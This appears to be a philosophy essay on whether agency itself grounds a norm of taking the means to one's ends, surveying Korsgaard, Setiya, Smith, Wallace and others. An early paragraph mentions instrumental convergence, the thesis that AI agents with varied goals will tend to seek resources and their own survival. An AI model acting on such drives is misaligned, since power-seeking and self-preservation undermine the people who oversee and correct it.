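# Does Agency Itself Require Taking the Means to One's Ends? Instrumental Norms, Setiya, Velleman, and Arguments about Artificial Agents

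## What an instrumental norm is and what it would mean for agency to ground one

An instrumental norm is a standard that directs agents to take the means to their ends. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, observed that most philosophers regard such a requirement as uncontroversial but have not said what grounds it. One proposal is that agency itself does, so that anyone who desires, intends or acts at all is subject to the norm, whatever her ends are and whether or not they are worth having. Kieran Setiya thinks agency has too little structure to ground such a norm, while David Velleman thinks it has enough, because he takes action to involve an aim of understanding oneself.

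The dispute also interests people who argue about AI, because some of their arguments move from "it is an agent" to "it will take the means to its goals". One example is the argument for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals (goals they pursue for their own sake) will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources or surviving.

Mara intends to catch the 7 a.m. train tomorrow. She believes that she will catch it only if she now decides to set an alarm, but she does not decide to set one. On another day, she has a passing desire to count the tiles on a wall, but she sees nothing good in counting them and has not decided to do it.

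Nearly everyone thinks Mara has gone wrong in the train case. That judgment rests on means-end coherence, the requirement not to intend an end, believe that you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, and yet fail to intend that means. In the tiles case, the question is whether her desire gives her even a weak reason to count the tiles. It does if the desire-satisfaction norm is true, that is, if the fact that an action serves one of your desires counts in favour of doing it.

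The two norms are independent. Coherence does not apply in front of the wall, because Mara intends nothing there. Her mistake about the train does not seem to depend on how much she wants to travel. Even if she dreads the journey and intends to make it only because she promised, her failure to decide about the alarm is just as odd.

Opinion divides more over the tiles. In *Instrumental Mythology*, Schroeder (2005) discussed a similar case, a person who, unlike Mara, has adopted an end, which is to count the blades of grass on the White House lawn. Joseph Raz and most other writers find it obvious that such a person may have no reason to count, and they infer that having an end does not by itself give anyone a reason to take the means. Schroeder distrusts the intuition. People usually mention reasons in order to weigh them, so saying that there is a reason to do something suggests that the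 reason is weighty enough to consider, and this sounds false when the reason is real but tiny. His example is that you have a reason to eat your car. This sounds absurd, but a little less so once he adds that the car contains the recommended daily allowance of iron, and less again when he concedes that this is an extremely weak reason.

If Schroeder is right, a firm sense that Mara has no reason to count does not refute the desire-satisfaction norm. But his diagnosis only removes an objection, so a defender still needs a positive argument for the norm, perhaps one that derives it from the nature of desire.

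### What means-end coherence requires

The usual formula, as Brunero gives it, is that rationality requires that if one intends to X, and believes one will X only if one intends to Y, then one intends to Y. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) adds the times. An agent is incoherent at a time *t* when all of the following hold:

- she intends at *t* to do E;
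- she believes at *t* that she will do E only if she intends at *t* to do M;
- she does not intend at *t* to do M.

Each condition is needed because a looser one would wrongly count some people as incoherent. Wanting the end is not enough, since someone can coherently want to own a BMW and still decline the sort of job that would pay for one. The agent must also think the means necessary. A person who intends to go to Alaska and knows that a flight would get her there need not intend to fly, since she may intend to go by sea.

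The belief must also concern *intending* the means, as some odd examples show. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, reports two from John Broome. In the first, you intend to fly to Venice tomorrow and must wake at six to do so, but your neighbour's donkey wakes you at six every morning, so you don't need to intend to wake then. Restricting the requirement to actions would exclude this case, since waking is arguably not something a person does, but it would not exclude the second, which Broome adapted from Frances Kamm. A doctor intends to relieve a patient's pain with morphine and believes that the necessary dose will kill the patient as a side effect. She also intends to admit a new patient, but every bed is full, so she can do so only if she kills an existing patient. Killing is an action, and she believes it is necessary for the admission. Yet she can coherently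 lack any intention to kill, because she believes that she will kill the patient anyway. Núñez knows of no one who considers people in such cases irrational.

Intending an end also doesn't require intending every necessary means right away. A new doctoral student who intends to earn the degree will one day have to submit the final paperwork, but she can trust herself to form that intention when the day comes. This is why Mara's belief is about what she decides *now*. If she expected to decide at bedtime, or if somebody always woke her at six, she could leave the alarm alone without fault. Raz concluded from such restrictions that real opportunities for incoherence may be very rare.

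The agent's belief about the means is what counts, whether it is true or false. A driver who intends to reach Memphis, wrongly believes that he must stay on a certain highway, and intends to stay on it has coherent attitudes, even though he is mistaken about the route. Beliefs that fall short of certainty raise a harder question. Suppose I believe that I will arrive on time only if I steal my neighbour's car, which I refuse to do, but I also see a very small chance of making it by bicycle. Some philosophers think that I may still rationally intend to arrive on time. The encyclopedia's suggested reply is that I may have only the goal of arriving on time, which is less than an intention.

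### Having a reason and being coherent

The definition does not require that the end be worth pursuing. Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, gives the example of someone at a fair who intends to ride the rollercoaster, believes that she must stand in line to ride it, and does not intend to stand in line. She is irrational even if she ought not to be at the fair at all.

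Whether an agent's attitudes and actions fit with one another is a different question from what she has reason to do, or ought to do. A reason counts in favour of an action but can be outweighed by other reasons, while what one ought to do depends on how the reasons weigh against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who wants a gin and tonic and intends to have one, but whose bottle of gin in fact contains petrol. Her attitudes cohere if she intends to mix the contents with tonic. But if reasons depend on how things actually are, she has no reason to drink the result.

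If a madman intends to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it, intending to press the button would make his attitudes cohere, but whether he *ought* to intend it depends on one's theory of reasons. On what the encyclopedia calls a desire-based theory, agents ought to do whatever best satisfies their strongest present intrinsic desires, so he ought to intend it. On a value-based theory, reasons depend on what is worth achieving independently of anyone's desires, so presumably he ought not. The desire-satisfaction norm is weaker than the desire-based theory because it implies only that the madman's desire counts for something. Someone who believes in independent values could accept the norm and still hold that the value of human life far outweighs his desire.

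Because of this gap, proving the desire-satisfaction norm would not also establish the other norm. Suppose the desire-satisfaction norm is true and Mara does want to catch her train. Then she has a reason to set the alarm. But people have reasons to do many things they blamelessly leave undone, and, as Way points out, there is nothing wrong in general with failing to intend what one has merely some reason to intend. Mara's fault about the train looks strict, and her having a reason to set the alarm would not explain that.

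### Wide and narrow scope

Philosophers state means-end coherence in two ways that differ in how much the word "requires" governs.

On the narrow-scope reading, if you intend to do E and believe that you will do E only if you intend to do M, then rationality requires you to intend to do M.

On the wide-scope reading, rationality requires that [if you intend to do E and believe that you will do E only if you intend to do M, then you intend to do M].

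On the narrow-scope reading, given her intention and belief, Mara can comply only by deciding to set the alarm. On the wide-scope reading, she can also comply by giving up her intention to catch the train, or by ceasing to believe that catching it depends on her deciding to set the alarm.

The main argument for wide scope uses the case of a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Under the narrow-scope requirement, rationality requires him to intend the killing. If people ought to do what rationality requires, then he ought to intend it, which nobody wants to accept. White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, describes this "bootstrapping" objection as a familiar problem for theories on which intending an end directly provides a reason for the means. On such theories, the ruler would create a justification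 for murder simply by deciding to stay in power. The wide-scope requirement avoids this result because it forbids only a combination of attitudes, which the ruler can escape by giving up his intention to stay in power.

Another response is to keep the narrow scope and deny that people always ought to do what rationality requires. The wide-scope response may be less secure than it looks. Schroeder illustrates the difficulty, which Raz raised, with a gallon of milk. If you ought to buy milk and the shop stocks two brands, it does not follow that you ought to buy brand A. But if you have *a reason* to buy milk, then plausibly you have a reason to buy brand A and a reason to buy brand B, though no further reason to buy both. Suppose, then, that the ruler has a reason to satisfy the wide-scope requirement. Killing the rival is one way to satisfy it, just as buying brand A is one way to buy milk,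 so the ruler has some reason to kill. Defenders of wide scope can reject Raz's principle about reasons, but they need an argument for doing so, and Schroeder finds the principle natural and plausible.

A defender also has to say what reason there is to be coherent. Niko Kolodny pressed this question hardest, and Way reports that he thinks it outlandish to rank "psychic tidiness" alongside pleasure, friendship and knowledge as something worth having for its own sake. Broome later held that rationality requires coherence, but that whether anyone ought to meet this requirement is a further question. His view keeps the requirement but doesn't explain its authority, which an appeal to agency is meant to supply.

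### Deriving a norm from agency

Constitutivism is the view that some norms bind agents because of what it is to be an agent or to act. Deriving an instrumental norm from agency requires a premise about what desire, intention or action is. The argument must then show that this premise yields a standard by which agents can do well or badly, and that the standard has authority, meaning that agents really have reason to meet it.

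Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, explains the strategy through chess. Someone who moves the pieces legally but doesn't try to achieve checkmate is not really playing. Checkmate is therefore a constitutive aim of chess, meaning that every episode of playing has this aim, and having it is part of what makes the episode chess. This premise yields a standard, because moves are better or worse according to whether they bring checkmate closer. It also accounts for the standard's authority. A player who asks why she should care about capturing the queen can be answered without appeal to anything outside the game, because she would not be playing chess if she were not aiming at checkmate. Katsafanas combines the standard and its authority in a principle he calls Success, which says that if something aims at a goal, the goal is its standard of success and generates reasons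 for action.

The most modest constitutivism he describes is meant to establish only an instrumental norm. Its premise is that to act is to bring something about, typically in the pattern "I want X, I can get X by doing Y, so I do Y", and its conclusion is that agents should take the known, available and necessary means to their ends. The madman and the ruler are a problem here as well, because if every aim generates reasons, their aims do too.

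Any argument of this kind may build too much into its premise. Suppose someone defines driving as operating a vehicle in obedience to the traffic laws. It follows that every driver has reason to stop at red lights, but only because the definition includes the laws, and people plainly can drive without caring about them. It is far more credible to define driving as just operating a vehicle, but far less follows from that definition. Katsafanas thinks that constitutivists are constantly tempted to defend a thin account of action and then draw their conclusions from a rich one.

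The standard must also be one that agents can fail to meet. Katsafanas credits Peter Railton and Philip Clark with the objection that if every action has some feature, and that feature is the standard of success for action, then every action succeeds and no one can act badly. Immanuel Kant's remark that whoever wills the end also wills the indispensable means, and that this is an analytic truth, has the same problem if taken literally. Since Mara does not intend the means, she would not intend to catch the train at all. We would have misdescribed her case, and there would be no imperative for her to disobey. Kant did add a qualification, which is that the agent wills the means so far as reason has decisive influence on her. A few philosophers, including Stephen Finlay, accept that this sort of incoherence is impossible, but most think that Mara's situation is an ordinary human one.

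The usual remedy is to distinguish having an aim from achieving it. A chess player must try for checkmate, but she can still lose. Applied to means-end coherence, this remedy treats a *disposition* to be coherent as part of intending, so Mara can have the disposition and still lapse tonight. Way, following Kolodny, objects that this is too weak. The requirement was supposed to hold every time, but a reason to have a disposition is not a reason to exercise it on every occasion, so nothing yet follows about what Mara should do tonight.

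Such derivations belong to a wider project that Setiya, in *Reasons without Rationalism*, calls ethical rationalism. This is the view that the standards of practical reason derive from the nature of practical thought or agency, independently of ethical virtue. Many attempts to carry out the project rely on the guise of the good, the thesis that whoever acts for a reason sees the action as good or justified in some respect. The thesis adds content to the premise about agency, because an agent who must see merit in what she does has taken a view that can be mistaken. It also makes the premise easier to attack. If Mara gave in and counted the tiles for a reason but saw nothing good in doing so, the thesis would be false.

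But ethical rationalism can do without the guise of the good. In *The Standards of Practical Reasoning*, a critical study of Setiya's book, Silverstein (2010) points to two versions that do, Velleman's and the Humean view, which tries to derive instrumental standards from the claim that desires are what move people to act.

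## Deriving the norm from desire

The Humean view starts from a theory of what moves people to act, which philosophers trace to David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, calls this the standard story of action. An agent has a final desire, which is a desire for something for its own sake, and a belief about how moving her body will bring it about. The two combine to form an instrumental desire, a desire for the means, which moves her body. Someone who wants relief from thirst and believes that the glass in front of her holds water comes to want to pick up the glass, and so she picks it up.

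Anyone who hopes to derive the desire-satisfaction norm from this story can argue as follows:

1. To desire something is to be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about.
2. Every action comes from a desire of this kind together with a belief about means.
3. So the work of practical thought, the thinking that leads to action, is to get from desires to what will satisfy them.
4. So practical thought is good to the extent that it serves the agent's desires.
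5. So the fact that an action serves one of an agent's desires counts in favour of doing it.

Steps 1 and 2 describe agents, while steps 4 and 5 evaluate what they think and do. Philosophers dispute even the description. Sinhababu (2009) defends a strong version of it, on which reasoning can give someone a new desire only by starting from a desire she already has. Setiya rejects step 2.

Even if the description is right, step 3 is ambiguous, because the "work" of practical thought could mean what it usually does or what it is supposed to do. If it means what practical thought usually does, step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 4 does not follow from step 3. Step 4 follows only if "work" means what practical thought is supposed to do, and steps 1 and 2 do not support step 3 in that sense.

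But a disposition can fail to operate without anything having gone wrong. Some people are disposed to sneeze when they walk into bright light. If one of them walks outside on a sunny day and doesn't sneeze, she has not done anything badly. A defender of the derivation must explain why failing to pursue what one desires is different, and defining desire as a disposition does not help explain this.

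Explaining an action is also different from justifying it. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, distinguishes motivating reasons, the desires and beliefs that explain what someone does, from normative reasons, the considerations that justify doing it. An especially perverse person may even act on a consideration she knows counts against her action. Velleman thinks that the explanatory role of desires bears on what to do, but he reaches this conclusion by adding an aim of self-understanding.

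Mara wants for a moment to count the tiles, so by step 1 she is disposed to count them, other things being equal. If she stops and counts, her desire explains why. If she walks on, perhaps a stronger desire prevailed or the disposition failed to operate. All of this is consistent with her having had no reason to count them.

The derivation remains appealing partly because it would tie people's reasons closely to what can move them. Korsgaard denied that Humean theories have any special advantage in this respect, and Hubin (1999), in *What's special about humeanism*, replied that they do connect reasons with motivation in a unique and attractive way. If Hubin is right, that supports the conclusion, but it still does not justify the step from description to evaluation.

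### Hume on reason and passion

Hume himself may not have wanted the conclusion. He held that reason discovers truth and falsehood. A passion, which for him includes a desire, is an "original existence". It does not represent the world, so it cannot be true or false, and it cannot conflict with reason. This is why he wrote that it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on his finger.

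In the same passage, Hume said that preferring one's own acknowledged lesser good to one's greater good is not contrary to reason either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this claim does not fit a desire-based theory of reasons. On such a theory, a person who knowingly chooses her total ruin against her strongest desires has made a mistake. On Hume's view, she has not gone against reason unless she has a false belief, and even then only the belief is unreasonable. The same is true of someone who chooses means that will not achieve her end.

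Jean Hampton, Elijah Millgram and Korsgaard therefore read Hume as a sceptic about practical reason altogether, who accepted no instrumental norm. John Broome describes a case that is difficult for this position. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he will escape only if he intends to go through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. He has no false belief, so on the sceptical reading Hume would have to say either that the case is impossible or that nothing about it is irrational.

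Setiya objected to the sceptical reading in a 2004 paper. *Hume and Practical Reason* (2013) also rejects it and attributes to Hume a conception of practical reason that differs from Kant's. Smith takes Hume to accept at least a norm of instrumental coherence. On Smith's reading, if a man's only final desire were to have fun, regardless of the harm to others, and he would have fun torturing a baby, Hume might have to criticise him for *not* torturing the baby. The man's restraint would suggest that he had either ignored his evidence or failed to move from his end to the means.

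Hume's text leaves some room for the non-sceptical reading. His argument is about a faculty that discovers truths, so there could be other standards for judging how people decide. But someone who relies on Hume's psychology would still have to say what those standards are, and the standard story of action doesn't include them.

### Whether an instrumental desire is a separate state

It must also be possible to violate a norm, and one account of instrumental desire seems to rule this out. Smith wrote in 2004 that instrumental desires are "nothing over and above" the final desires and means-end beliefs that explain them. If that were the whole account, nobody with the final desire and the belief could fail to desire the means.

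Smith avoids this result because he requires the two states to be suitably related. In his later statement, they combine when the agent exercises her capacity to be instrumentally coherent. She is at fault if she has this capacity but fails to exercise it, and excused if she lacks it. This coherence concerns desires and comes in degrees. The strength of an instrumental desire should be proportional to the strength of the final desire and to the probability the agent assigns to the means working. Means-end coherence, by contrast, concerns intentions and necessary means.

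Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, asks why we should believe Smith's account of what instrumental desires are. Suppose Jane wants to stay healthy and believes that exercise is a means to that end. If she is fully rational, she necessarily wants to exercise. A popular argument is that her desire to exercise consists in her desire for health, her belief and her rationality, because this would explain the necessary connection.

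Cox replies that "fully rational" has two meanings. If it means that Jane conforms to the principles of rationality, the connection is necessary, but her wanting to exercise is part of what her conformity consists in, so her conformity cannot be part of what her wanting consists in. Similarly, paying your taxes is part of obeying the law, but obeying the law is not part of what makes something a payment. If "fully rational" means only that Jane is *disposed* to conform, the connection is no longer strictly necessary, because a disposition can fail to show itself even when nothing interferes.

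This ambiguity also matters for the Humean derivation. On the first meaning, calling Jane rational already assumes that she should want the means, so it cannot be used to prove that she should. On the second, we still need to show that failing to want the means would be a fault.

Cox thinks a better argument comes from how instrumental desires disappear. If Jane learns that exercise does nothing for her health, and she had no other reason for wanting to exercise, shestops wanting to at once, as we would expect if the belief were part of the desire. If the belief had merely caused the desire, we would need to add that the desire lasts only as long as the belief does. We would also expect this dependence to fail sometimes, leaving instrumental desires without the beliefs that caused them, which Cox says nobody has observed. A separate state would also be redundant, because Jane's desire for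 health, her belief and her rationality already dispose her to exercise.

Cox presents this as support for an empirical hypothesis, which seems the right level of confidence. The claim about stray desires is hard to test because, if Jane still wanted to exercise after losing her belief, a defender could say that she had come to want it for its own sake. But even if Smith's account is right, people can fail to desire the means, as long as they can have the final desire and the belief without the two combining. The account is therefore compatible with a norm but doesn't establish one.

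### Smith's ideal agent

Smith's own attempt to supply one depends on what Judith Jarvis Thomson calls goodness-fixing kinds, whose nature sets a standard for their members. A toaster is a device for warming and browning bread, so a good toaster does this without burning it. Not all kinds set such a standard; pebbles and clouds, for example, do not. Smith argues that agents, like toasters, are a goodness-fixing kind. To be an agent is to have the capacity to realise one's final desires, given one's beliefs. A good agent therefore has, and exercises to a high degree, the capacities to know the world she lives in and to realise her final desires in it.

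If this is correct, it fills the gap at step 3, because failing to realise one's desires counts as a failure by the standard for agents. But a standard for a kind does not automatically give anyone a reason. Good burglars steal without getting caught, but it does not follow that burglars have a reason to steal. Smith connects the standard for agents to reasons through a separate theory of value. On this theory, an outcome is good relative to an agent if and only if her ideal counterpart, the version of her that fully meets the standard for agents, would desire it for its own sake. Whatever supports the claim that an outcome is good is then a reason to desire it, and so to act to bring it about.

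If the ideal counterpart keeps all the actual agent's final desires, Mara has some reason to count the tiles. Smith's 2024 account of the Humean ideal also requires the counterpart's desires to be suitably general and to form a maximally unified set, so the counterpart might lack a passing desire to count the tiles on one particular wall.

David Enoch, a critic of constitutivism, grants in *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails* that the general strategy is attractive because it promises to account for the authority of reasons without metaphysical mystery. Smith thinks the purely Humean ideal is unstable. A novelist might want, for its own sake, to believe that her book is good. To realise this desire she must believe it whether or not it is true, but to exercise her capacity for knowledge she must believe it only if it is true. An agent who perfectly exercised her capacities to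 realise her desires and to gain knowledge would have to meet both requirements.

A Humean can reply that ideal agents score well on one scale or the other, and that their minds contain some tension. Smith thinks we should accept this only if no other account of the ideal agent involves less tension. In his alternative, the ideal agent also has a final desire not to interfere with her own exercise of her capacity for knowledge, and this desire is strong enough to override desires like the novelist's. He then extends it to her future exercise of that capacity, then to her capacity to realise her desires, and then to keeping both capacities in existence. Finally, he extends it to other people, because an agent stands in much the same relation to them as to her future self, whose beliefs and desires she also cannot directly control. On this account, every ideal agent desires to help others have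 these capacities and not to interfere with their use.

With these additions, Smith's norm is no longer purely instrumental. The ruler who will stay in power only if he kills his rival has an ideal counterpart whose desire not to interfere overrides his desire for power. This is a welcome result, but it comes from the added desires, so it depends on the argument for adding them.

Michael Bukowski objects that the norm cannot be derived from desire without importing norms. Lindeman answers his criticisms in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*. One of his targets is the assumption that an ideal agent must do what she can to *remain* ideal, since a good missile destroys itself. Lindeman replies that anything with a function must last until it has done its part. A missile has done its part when it hits the target, but realising one's final desires has no such finishing point.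 Someone who wants to care for her family, for example, does not have a task she can complete.

Bukowski also doubts that an agent's relation to other people is similar enough to her relation to her future self. On Lindeman's reading, Smith doesn't need to claim that the two relations are similar in general. An agent may come to depend on anyone for help or non-interference, so only an agent who desires to help everyone is certain not to undermine her own future capacities by harming someone she will need.

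This last argument seems weaker than the reply about missiles. A rival who keeps his capacities may use them to destroy the ruler's, so helping everyone puts one's own capacities at risk as well as protecting them. Smith's 2024 version avoids this problem by placing ideal agents in a world where everyone else is ideal too, but that adds a lot to a premise about what it is to be an agent.

Bukowski's remaining criticism goes back to the burglar. Smith's theory of value is about the desires of a fully *rational* counterpart, who may differ from an excellent member of the kind "agent". Lindeman answers that a fully rational counterpart would at least share the added desires, because without them the counterpart might interfere with her own thinking and be right about what is desirable only by luck. This connects the two ideals, provided that Smith's theory of value is true. Lindeman says that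 the success of Smith's project depends on defending that theory and his account of what agents are for, and she is not convinced that the project succeeds.

Smith's 1994 book *The Moral Problem* relied on the hope that ideal reasoners would all come to desire the same things, but he now thinks his case for this was circular. He instead compares accounts of the ideal agent by how simple they are and how robustly ideal agents do what they have most reason to do. The Humean ideal does badly on robustness, even with self-control added, because an agent's later desires may conflict with her earlier ones and other people may get in her way. The desires Smith adds make her more secure. He leaves for later the argument that his account is the best available.

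Smith also claims less for agency itself in the new version. He counts sharks, and perhaps some insects, as agents, because desires and beliefs about means explain their behaviour. But he holds that a being has normative reasons only if it can believe that failing to act on them would leave it open to criticism. A shark is therefore an agent with no normative reasons to do anything. If so, a being can be an agent without being subject to an instrumental norm that gives reasons.

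### The argument from Carroll's regress

Some philosophers have tried to derive the norm without an account of what agents are for. They adapt a puzzle about logic that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Achilles offers a Tortoise two premises, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing. The Tortoise accepts both but not the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too but still does not draw the conclusion. Adding more premises won't help, because the Tortoise does not infer anything from them.

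The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the practical version. Suppose Mara never took the means to any of her ends. We might urge her to adopt another end, that of doing what instrumental rationality requires. She could agree and be no better off, since she would not take the means to that end either.

Peter Railton used the regress in 1997 to answer a sceptic who asks why she should comply with the norms of practical rationality. He argued that her question already commits her to instrumental rationality, because she is asking whether compliance would advance her ends. This commitment cannot be just another end she might drop, or the regress would begin. The sceptic can agree that it is not an end, regard it as a capacity she has, and still ask why she should exercise it.

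Korsgaard used the regress against philosophers who think it is simply a normative fact that we ought to be coherent. If someone did not apply this fact to her actions, a further fact that she ought to apply it would not help her. One reply is that anyone who asks why she should do what she ought to do has not fully understood what "ought" means.

In 2001, James Dreier drew the stronger conclusion that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental, which amounts to a desire-based theory. He argued that nobody could give reasons to a person who refused to move from ends to means, so accepting instrumental rationality is a condition of being receptive to reasons at all.

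The premise may well be true, but it doesn't support that conclusion. A person must be able to hear to take advice over the telephone, but we can't infer from this which advice is good. Someone who believes in values independent of desire can agree that we need to be able to find means, and add that we need this ability to act on the reasons those values provide. The comparison with belief supports the same objection, because the available evidence for a conclusion may be enough to give someone a reason to believe it, even if she is not disposed to draw the inference.

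Dreier's argument also concerns a person who never moves from ends to means, whereas Mara does so all day and fails only with the alarm. She has the capacity that responding to reasons requires, so the argument doesn't establish what is wrong with her failure to use it tonight, or whether her desire to count the tiles gave her any reason to count them.

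## Deriving the norm from intention and the will

Mara merely wants to count the tiles, but she *intends* to catch the train. Only her failure to take the means to catch the train looks like a clear mistake, so intention may be a better starting point than desire.

In 1785, Kant distinguished categorical imperatives, which apply to people whatever their ends are, from hypothetical imperatives, which apply to people because of an end they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates hypothetical imperatives with "If you intend to go to law school, take the LSAT", an American entrance test. This imperative doesn't apply to anyone who has no end that the test would serve. Kant gave a long and intricate argument for the authority of the categorical imperative, but he thought that hypothetical ones needed "no special discussion", because whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable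 means in her power.

He used "willing" to mean something closer to intending than to wanting. Korsgaard's *How We Can Be Free* (2024) explains the connection in terms of causes. To will an end is to set yourself to cause it. Means are just the causes available to you, so when you set yourself to cause an end, you set yourself to use the means. If you only want an end, you have not set yourself to do anything.

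### How anyone could get it wrong

Taken literally, Kant's claim makes error impossible. He cannot have wanted that, because he thought of imperatives as commands to a will that can fail to follow them.

We could read him as claiming only that rationality *requires* anyone who wills the end to will the means. On this reading people can violate the requirement, but the claim only restates means-end coherence and doesn't explain why rationality requires it.

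Korsgaard tries to keep the connection with the nature of willing. In her view, the principle of taking the means is constitutive of volition, or willed action, but not every attempt at volition meets its constitutive standards. Similarly, a French sentence with a wrong verb ending is still French, though defective, and the rule it breaks is part of what makes French the language it is. Likewise, Mara has set herself to catch the train, but she has done so badly.

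This leaves a difficulty about bad ends. Kant's examples include a doctor who intends to cure a patient and a poisoner who intends to kill a victim. Each would be incoherent if he did not intend the means he believed necessary. On a narrow-scope reading, reason would command the poisoner to administer the poison while the moral law forbade it. Korsgaard avoids the contradiction by making the command conditional on both the end and the means being at least morally permissible, so the poisoner has no reason to administer the poison.

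That is the right result about his reasons. But if he intends the killing and never gets round to obtaining the poison, his fault looks just like the doctor's, and Korsgaard's condition doesn't seem to explain it. She says that the general principle of taking the means binds all rational beings without condition, so she could reply that the poisoner violates the principle even though he has no reason to obtain the poison. She would then still have to explain what authority the principle has over him.

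### Korsgaard's argument from commitment

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, which she first published in 1997, Korsgaard argued that neither of the two traditional accounts of the principle works. Empiricists, who start from desire, cannot explain how it guides anyone, and rationalists cannot explain how it motivates anyone. She based its authority on autonomy instead, the idea that agents give laws to themselves. Her first argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, goes roughly like this:

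1. To will an end, as opposed to wanting it, is to commit oneself to realising it.
2. People realise ends by taking means, so committing oneself to an end includes committing oneself to the means it requires.
3. So an agent who wills an end and does not take the means fails to live up to a commitment that she herself has made.

Willing an end involves making the commitment but not necessarily keeping it, so Mara can will the end and still go wrong. Because the commitment is her own, she cannot dismiss it as someone else's demand.

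If "commit" means only "settle on", though, the conclusion is just that Mara has not done what she settled on doing. Korsgaard means more by it. She thinks an agent who wills an end prescribes it to herself as a law, which involves taking the end to be good in some sense and thinking there is a reason to pursue it.

She gives two arguments for this stronger claim. The first is that an action is mine, and not just the product of psychological forces in me, only if I could fail to follow through on my choice. She thinks the idea of such a failure makes sense only if I have accepted a general principle that I could fail to live up to. The second is that to stay committed despite distractions, a person must be able to tell herself why she should, and "I wanted it yesterday" is not a good enough reason. Even a "heroic existentialist", who chooses an end without supposing that anything about it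 is independently good, must regard her own choice as giving her a reason.

### Commitment without endorsement

Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, argues that people can commit themselves to ends they do not endorse. In a spiteful mood, someone might resolve to burn all his roommate's books without believing that this is good in any way. The resolution is still his own, and he could fail to carry it out, for example by forgetting the cookbooks in the kitchen. He can fail in this way even if no principle justifies the burning, and he doesn't have to suppose that resolving to burn the books makes it good to do so.

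Wallace also describes someone who thinks he shouldn't buy a bottle of rum but goes out to buy one anyway. He finds the first shop closed and the second out of stock, and he keeps looking. Suppose he then intended to try a third shop and believed he would get there only if he now decided to drive, but did not decide to. He would be as incoherent as Mara, even though he never endorsed the end. Korsgaard's first argument does not explain this incoherence.

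Wallace grants that such intentions are a poor basis for long-term plans. If I believe that I ought to spend next Saturday working at the office, it would be peculiar to say that I intend to stay home and watch the game, because I would be hoping not to carry out the intention. The book-burner will almost certainly stop if he becomes interested in a football game on television, since by then his anger will have faded. But these points only limit how long such intentions last and how far we can plan around them.

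A comparison with belief supports Wallace. It is paradoxical to say "This is true, but I don't believe it", but not to say "I really ought to do this, but I'm going to do that instead." Believing something commits a person to its truth, but choosing something does not seem to commit her to its being good.

Wallace therefore holds that choosing is committing oneself to a plan of the form "I shall do *x* in order to *y*", whether or not one thinks the plan justified. This fits the rum case, but it removes Korsgaard's explanation of why the commitment has authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wallace instead explains that authority by the belief that the end is possible, which he thinks every intention involves.

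Brunero's proposal also does without endorsement. If Mara's belief about the alarm is true, her failure to decide ensures that she will not carry out her intention. Incoherence therefore guarantees that either the belief is false or the intention will fail. This explains what is defective about the combination, and it applies to the poisoner as well as the doctor. But it gives the poisoner no reason to become coherent, since it is good if his intention fails.

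### Korsgaard's argument from the loss of the will

The second argument is about a person who never follows through. Suppose Mara let timidity, idleness or depression divert her from every end she set herself. Her desire to travel and the desires that drew her away from it would each prevail in turn. There would be no difference between her will and her impulses, so she would never really will anything. Korsgaard says she would not exist as an agent. To be an agent, then, Mara must conform to the instrumental principle.

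Kolodny replies that a single lapse does not threaten anyone's agency. Mara takes the means to her ends all day, and she will still be an agent tomorrow if she doesn't set the alarm tonight. The argument gives her a reason to conform only when she has failed so often that one more failure would threaten her agency.

Korsgaard could go back to the idea of a constitutive standard. Someone who gets one verb ending wrong still speaks French but has broken a rule, and Mara's lapse tonight would be a mistake in the same sense. This may be true, but the threat to Mara's agency was supposed to explain why she must conform, and it does not explain why she must do so tonight.

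### Whether the instrumental principle can stand alone

Korsgaard also concluded that the instrumental principle cannot be the only norm of practical reason. She argued that people are required to take the means to their ends only if other norms direct them to adopt certain ends.

Her 2024 paper suggests one way to fill in the argument. Willing an end can give us a reason to take the means only if we have a reason to will the end. She allows that this reason may come from a duty or from a principle of pursuing one's own happiness. If you have a duty to stay healthy, for example, you have a reason to exercise even if you don't care about your health. But if no norm gave us a reason to will any end, willing an end would never give us a reason to take the means.

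This seems right about reasons, but Wallace's examples suggest it is wrong about coherence. The book-burner may have no reason to burn the books, and so no reason to fetch matches. But he is still incoherent if he intends to burn them, believes he will do so only if he now decides to fetch matches, and does not decide to. His mistake does not depend on whether there is any norm for choosing ends. Setiya also criticises Korsgaard, as part of his wider case that agency is too thin to supply standards of practical reason.

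### Planning and self-governance

Michael Bratman explains coherence by what plans do for people. Millgram outlines the theory in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's 2018 book of the same name. Plans usually start out sketchy, and the agent has to fill in the steps when the time comes. At noon, Mara's plan for the train didn't need to include an alarm, but by bedtime it did. An agent's plans must also be compatible with each other and with her beliefs, and once she has adopted a plan she needs a special reason to give it up.

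Bratman originally justified these norms by arguing that human minds are limited, so people cannot reconsider everything all the time. In Millgram's example, Timna plans to study for an exam for the next couple of hours, so she doesn't need to think about films, the gym or an extra shift at a restaurant. But this only shows that it is good to have a *policy* of sticking to plans. If Timna would make a better choice by reconsidering on this occasion, insisting on the plan looks like plan-worship. A utilitarian has the same problem if he refuses to lie because lying usually has bad results, even though he knows that this lie will have good ones.

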